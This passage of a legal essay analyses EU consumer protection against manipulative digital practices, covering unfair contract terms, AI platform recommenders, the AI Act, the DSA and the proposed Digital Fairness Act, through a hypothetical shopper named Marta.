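Her other objections apply mainly to standards that vary from person to person. Businesses could not know in advance what the law required of them, and lower courts in different countries would reach different results. She also considers profiling too inaccurate to justify giving individuals different legal rights. These arguments are strong against asking how Marta in particular reacts to countdowns, but weaker against a general ban on timing offers by predicted tiredness, which would apply equally to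 every user and would not require the law to predict anything. Goanta also warns that a focus on software can distract from people who lie to consumers, including influencers who hide that they are advertising.

The 2007 proposal creates similar uncertainty because it leaves each case to the judge's view of the facts. Goanta suggests *Compass Banca* as a more practical starting point for reform.

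Ferretti (2025), in *The Consumer Image under EU law*, starts from the same ruling. He considers the broader proposals for digital vulnerability too complex, politically questionable and distant from current policy. He would keep the average consumer but interpret this figure as boundedly rational and dispositionally vulnerable. This is close to the "naturally vulnerable" consumer of Incardona and Poncibò, who wanted a more flexible test. Unlike them, Ferretti wants a fixed interpretation "without degrees of flexibility".

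A fixed interpretation would make the law more predictable, because the app company could no longer defend its countdown by assuming an alert and careful user. But it is harder to reconcile with *Compass Banca*, in which the Court allowed for biases but made their importance depend on the circumstances. The authority could assume that Marta is susceptible to pressure, though it would still need evidence that a ten-minute countdown was likely to change what she bought.

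## Proposals for digital contract terms and AI platforms

### Poncibò's 2023 article on unfair terms

Companies can also use contract terms to give themselves power over their customers. In *The UCTD 30 Years Later* (2023), Poncibò argues that the Unfair Contract Terms Directive (UCTD), the EU's 1993 law on standard terms, needs updating for digital services, and she looks for new unfair terms that could be blacklisted.

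The UCTD applies to terms that the trader and the consumer have not negotiated individually, which includes almost everything a user accepts by ticking a box. Under Article 3, such a term is unfair if, "contrary to the requirement of good faith", it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations, to the consumer's detriment. In *Aziz* (C-415/11, 2013), a Spanish mortgage dispute, the Court of Justice held that national courts should assess the imbalance by comparing the consumer's position under the term with their position under the national rules that would otherwise apply. To assess good faith, courts should ask whether a trader who dealt fairly with the consumer could reasonably expect that the consumer would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations.

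An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract remains in force if it can work without that term. Courts may not use the unfairness test to review the main subject of the contract or whether the price is good value, as long as those terms are in plain language. An annex lists 17 kinds of terms that may be unfair. The list is only a guide, so a court still has to apply the test to any term of a listed kind.

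Poncibò sorts the unfair terms of digital service providers into four groups: digital services and content, automation and personalization, prices and "free" services, and consumers' data rights.

In an invented example from the second group, the shopping app's delivery membership has a term that lets the company adjust each member's fee according to how they use the app. Marta and Jonas both join at €5 a month. After six months, the software predicts that Marta won't bother to cancel, and the company raises her fee to €7. Jonas often looks at rival shops, so he still pays €5.

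A court can review this term even though it concerns the price, because the Court of Justice held in *Invitel* (C-472/10, 2012) that the exception for prices does not cover mechanisms for changing them. Marta has a good argument because only the company can change the fee, and it could hardly expect her to have agreed to a fee that rises if she seems unlikely to leave. The annex also lists terms that let a trader alter a contract without a valid reason stated in the contract. But the company could reply that the annex allows some changes to open-ended contracts if consumers get reasonable notice and are free to leave. Courts in different countries might well disagree.

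### A blacklist or guidelines

Poncibò examines updating the law with a blacklist of digital contract terms, Commission guidelines on how to assess fairness, or both.

A blacklist banning terms that let a trader raise a consumer's fee on the basis of a profile would make Marta's case simple. The court would only have to read the contract, and the company would have known the rule when it wrote the term. Consumer associations could also search many contracts for such terms. *The UCTD 30 Years Later* covers the methods that institutions and researchers use to detect unfair terms online. *AI in search of unfairness* (2022) describes one existing tool, CLAUDETTE, an AI system that automatically finds unfair terms in consumer contracts. The paper concentrates on five kinds of clause: limits on liability, unilateral changes, unilateral termination, removal of content, and arbitration. Personalized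 fees are not a separate category, although the system might flag one as a unilateral change. Tools like this learn from labelled examples, so lawyers have to recognise a new kind of unfair term before the software can detect it.

Once the blacklist took effect, the company could also rewrite its term to set a standard fee of €9 and promise personal discounts of up to €4. Marta would get €2 off and Jonas €4 off, so both would pay the same as before, but the contract would no longer provide for an increase. A broader ban on prices that depend on a customer's behaviour would cover this version, but it would also cover loyalty discounts and car insurance that rewards careful driving.

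Guidelines could cover both versions of the term, and the Commission could revise them without new legislation. But they would not bind courts, so the company could keep charging Marta €7 until it lost a case. A blacklist is better for terms that are unfair in almost any form, such as a clause in which consumers give up their right to know that a price is personalized. Personalized fees are harder to blacklist because some versions benefit the customer. Neither guidelines nor a blacklist would stop the countdown Marta saw for the headphones, since the company can show it without a contract term.

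Poncibò linked her article to the Commission's Fitness Check, a review of how well the UCPD, the UCTD and the Consumer Rights Directive worked online between 2017 and 2023. According to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the review, published in October 2024, found that the three directives were still relevant and necessary but had gaps and legal uncertainties. Freshfields' *Digital Fitness Check and Digital Fairness Act* reports that some stakeholders wanted traders to summarise their key contract terms. Someone would have to decide what is essential, as with the short product label that Incardona and Poncibò proposed in 2007.

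The Commission does not appear to have taken up the idea of a blacklist for contract terms. In November 2026, it proposed a package of three consumer laws. Their titles list the existing laws they would amend or repeal, and the UCTD is not among them.

### Poncibò's 2024 chapter on AI platforms

Poncibò widened the question from contracts to whole platforms in her 2024 chapter *AI Platforms*, published in *The Cambridge Handbook of AI and Consumer Law*, which she co-edited with DiMatteo and Howells. The book's table of contents names Poncibò as the chapter's only author, but the publisher's website lists all three editors. The website also lists the editors as authors of Portinale and Abluton's *Artificial Intelligence for Consumers* (2024).

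Poncibò argues that AI-powered platforms significantly challenge consumers' autonomy. She concludes that the proposed AI Act, the DSA and consumer law need new articles for problems specific to AI. *AI and Consumer Protection*, a chapter on the same subject, also warns against applying consumer law to AI in isolation.

One overlap Poncibò covers between these laws concerns recommender systems, which select or rank the items a user sees. Portinale and Abluton describe them as a way to improve consumers' experience and increase companies' revenue. These aims can conflict, as in the following hypothetical case, which is not Poncibò's.

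Suppose the shopping app is a marketplace with 50 million monthly users in the EU. Its recommender ranks products by expected profit, which is the chance that a user will buy the product multiplied by what the company earns from the sale. During the day, the software's estimate is that Marta has a 5% chance of buying a €60 pair of headphones, which earns the company €6, and a 1% chance of buying the company's own €120 pair, which earns it €18. The expected profits are 30 cents and 18 cents, so the cheaper pair comes first. Late at night, her estimated chance of buying the expensive pair rises to 3%. Its expected profit is now 54 cents, so it moves to the top, even though nobody instructed the software to look for tired people.

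Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that materially distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It also bans systems that do so by exploiting vulnerabilities related to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, both bans apply only if the practice causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. They took effect on 2 February 2025. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems but did not propose relaxing these bans.

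The ranking would probably not break either of them. The company could say that its software predicts sales and does not manipulate anyone, and ordinary tiredness is not one of the listed vulnerabilities. An unwanted pair of headphones is also unlikely to meet the threshold of significant harm. The Commission's 2021 proposal required physical or psychological harm, but the final Act's recitals also include serious damage to a person's financial interests. Under the recitals, harm can accumulate, so a system that repeatedly led people in debt to buy things they could not afford might qualify. The UCPD has no harm threshold, so an authority using it would not have to show that the purchase harmed Marta.

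Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) seems a better fit. It prohibits online platforms from designing or operating their interfaces in a way that manipulates users or materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. But it does not apply to practices that the UCPD or data protection law covers. Ranking products for sale is a commercial practice, so the authority would normally have to return to the UCPD and its average-consumer standard.

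The DSA's specific rules on recommenders do apply. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms the main parameters of their recommenders and any options for changing them. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version that does not use profiling, meaning automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. MediaLaws' *Recalibrating Platforms' AI Systems* puts the threshold for very large platforms at 45 million monthly users in the EU, and adds that Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the risks of their algorithmic systems.

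Marta might therefore read that the ranking depends on her past behaviour and the time of day, but not necessarily that it favours more expensive products when she is tired. If she turned off profiling, the software could no longer use her history or typing errors, but it could still show everyone the €120 pair first after 11 p.m. On a smaller marketplace, she would not have the Article 38 option. A shop that sells only its own products is not normally an online platform under the DSA, so none of these articles would apply to it.

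**Consumer law.** The Consumer Rights Directive requires marketplaces to disclose the main parameters that determine the ranking of search results, and their relative importance. This helps Marta when she searches for headphones, but it does not cover suggestions on the home page. The Directive also requires online traders to tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalize a price. If the company charges Marta €126 for its €120 headphones, it must tell her that the price is personalized, but it does not have to tell her that she is paying €6 more than other customers, or why. Both duties have applied since May 2022. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* adds that anti-discrimination rules restrict the use of sensitive characteristics, such as race and gender, in setting prices.

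The three regimes thus overlap most in their disclosure requirements. To stop the late-night ranking itself, an authority would have to rely mainly on the UCPD's general clause and would face the same problems of proof as in the countdown case. This supports Poncibò's conclusion that new articles are needed, at least for systems that choose what to show people by predicting when they are easiest to persuade.

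### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act (DFA). As of December 2026, the European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text before it can become law. It would apply 12 months after entering into force.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, call the Act's name a misnomer, because the DFA would replace the whole UCPD, including its rules for ordinary shops. The DFA would also turn the directive into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) considers enforcement the more important reason for this change, since the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. The Commission could then fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in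 some cross-border cases.

The table compares the blog's account of the proposal with the present law.

| Subject | Present law | Proposed DFA |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising based on profiling | The DSA bans it on online platforms if it uses sensitive data, or if the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor | Extends these bans to other traders |
| Personalized prices | Traders must disclose that the price is personalized | Bans prices reasonably likely to harm consumers whom the trader knows with reasonable certainty to be minors or vulnerable |
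| Manipulative interfaces | The DSA ban applies only to online platforms and excludes practices covered by the UCPD | Bans them for all traders with an online interface and adds a blacklist |
| Vulnerability | Infirmity, age or credulity | Disability, age, credulity, or a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair judgement |

The DFA would restrict personalization less than the Commission once considered. According to the blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a wider ban on personalized advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, which is missing from the proposed article. In *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, Stroebele Romero (2026) reports that a Commission official told journalists personalized advertising would remain a lawful business model.

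The ban on harmful personalized prices would probably not help Marta. The company would have to know with reasonable certainty that she is vulnerable, and being tired at 11.40 p.m. is unlikely to count as a grave misfortune. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) would start from a broader idea of vulnerability that includes exhaustion and loneliness as well as financial pressure. She is a policy adviser at European Digital Rights, a network of groups that campaign for privacy and other rights online.

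Marta's best argument would be Article 10's general ban on interfaces that are likely to manipulate consumers or materially distort their economic behaviour. The ban does not require significant harm, and it would apply to a shop as well as a marketplace. It refers to "consumers", without the word "average", though courts may still use the average consumer to decide what counts as manipulation. They would also have to decide whether a ranking chosen by software is part of how a company organises its interface.

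The DFA would also generally require companies to let users turn off features that can encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and endless scrolling. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered having these features off by default, but rejected this partly because it could disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred that users opt in. That figure leaves out everyone who opposed EU action, so it does not measure what consumers in general want. Still, she has good reason to distrust an off switch, because companies made refusing cookies unnecessarily difficult. The Commission's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, replied that many adults like some of these features, such as the daily streaks in language-learning apps.

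### Gaps or duplication

BEUC, which represents national consumer organisations, had campaigned for the new law. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) estimated that unfair practices cause consumers at least €7.9 billion in financial harm a year. It called for turning personalized offers off by default, limiting personalized pricing and redefining the average consumer. The Commission's impact assessment later estimated that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year, including the value of lost time.

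BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* argues that the DSA and the AI Act are too limited in scope to replace general consumer law. It also cites a 2022 Commission study that found at least one dark pattern, a design that manipulates or deceives users, on 97% of the most popular websites and apps. This figure does not measure how much harm each dark pattern does.

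CCIA Europe, a technology trade association whose members would have to comply with the DFA, objects that the act duplicates existing law. In *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, Peters (2026) presents the association's argument that the DSA, the Consumer Rights Directive and data protection law already cover dark patterns, addictive design and personalized advertising, and that authorities should first enforce those rules consistently.

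This objection is too broad when applied to the advertising ban, which exempts platforms that the equivalent DSA rules already cover. The association also understates the gap in Article 25 of the DSA. It is more convincing about enforcement, because data protection, consumer and market surveillance authorities could all supervise the same chatbot. It also warns that the ban on repeatedly asking users to reconsider a choice could cover reminders to turn on multi-factor authentication. Lawmakers could fix that with an exception for security messages.

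Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that existing law often prohibits deceptive designs, but she draws the opposite conclusion. She argues that they have spread because regulators must complete a complex assessment to prove each one unfair. A blacklist would reduce that work, though it would not give authorities more staff or make them start more cases.

CCIA Europe also fears that the wider definition of vulnerability would force companies to monitor their users to find out who is in financial distress or has an addiction. But under the articles on personalized advertising and prices, traders need not process additional data to identify minors or vulnerable people. The objection is also much weaker for a company that already predicts when its users are tired, because it could comply by not using those predictions to sell them things.

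CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include both companies and regulators, made narrower proposals before the Commission published its text. Its *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) recommended that online traders stop showing profiled advertisements to people they are reasonably certain are minors, so that the same rules would apply on and off platforms. It also recommended that the DFA address overlaps with sector-specific rules, especially in enforcement. The Commission's advertising article is closer to CERRE's proposal on minors than to BEUC's request that personalized offers be off by default. The article would extend protection for children to more companies, but an adult like Marta would gain only the restriction on sensitive data.

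### Keeping a blacklist up to date

The DFA would partly address the problem of fixed lists going out of date. The Commission could add new dark patterns to the blacklist by delegated act, which is EU legislation it adopts itself under powers granted by Parliament and the Council. At present, only the legislature can change the UCPD's blacklist.

Sibony and colleagues welcome this power but would extend it to the whole blacklist, because unfair practices also change offline. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out a constitutional limit on the power, which is that the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature. The Commission could probably add another version of a fake notification to the list. A ban on using predicted tiredness to time offers would be harder to justify as an update, because Parliament and the Council had not chosen to prohibit that form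 of personalization.
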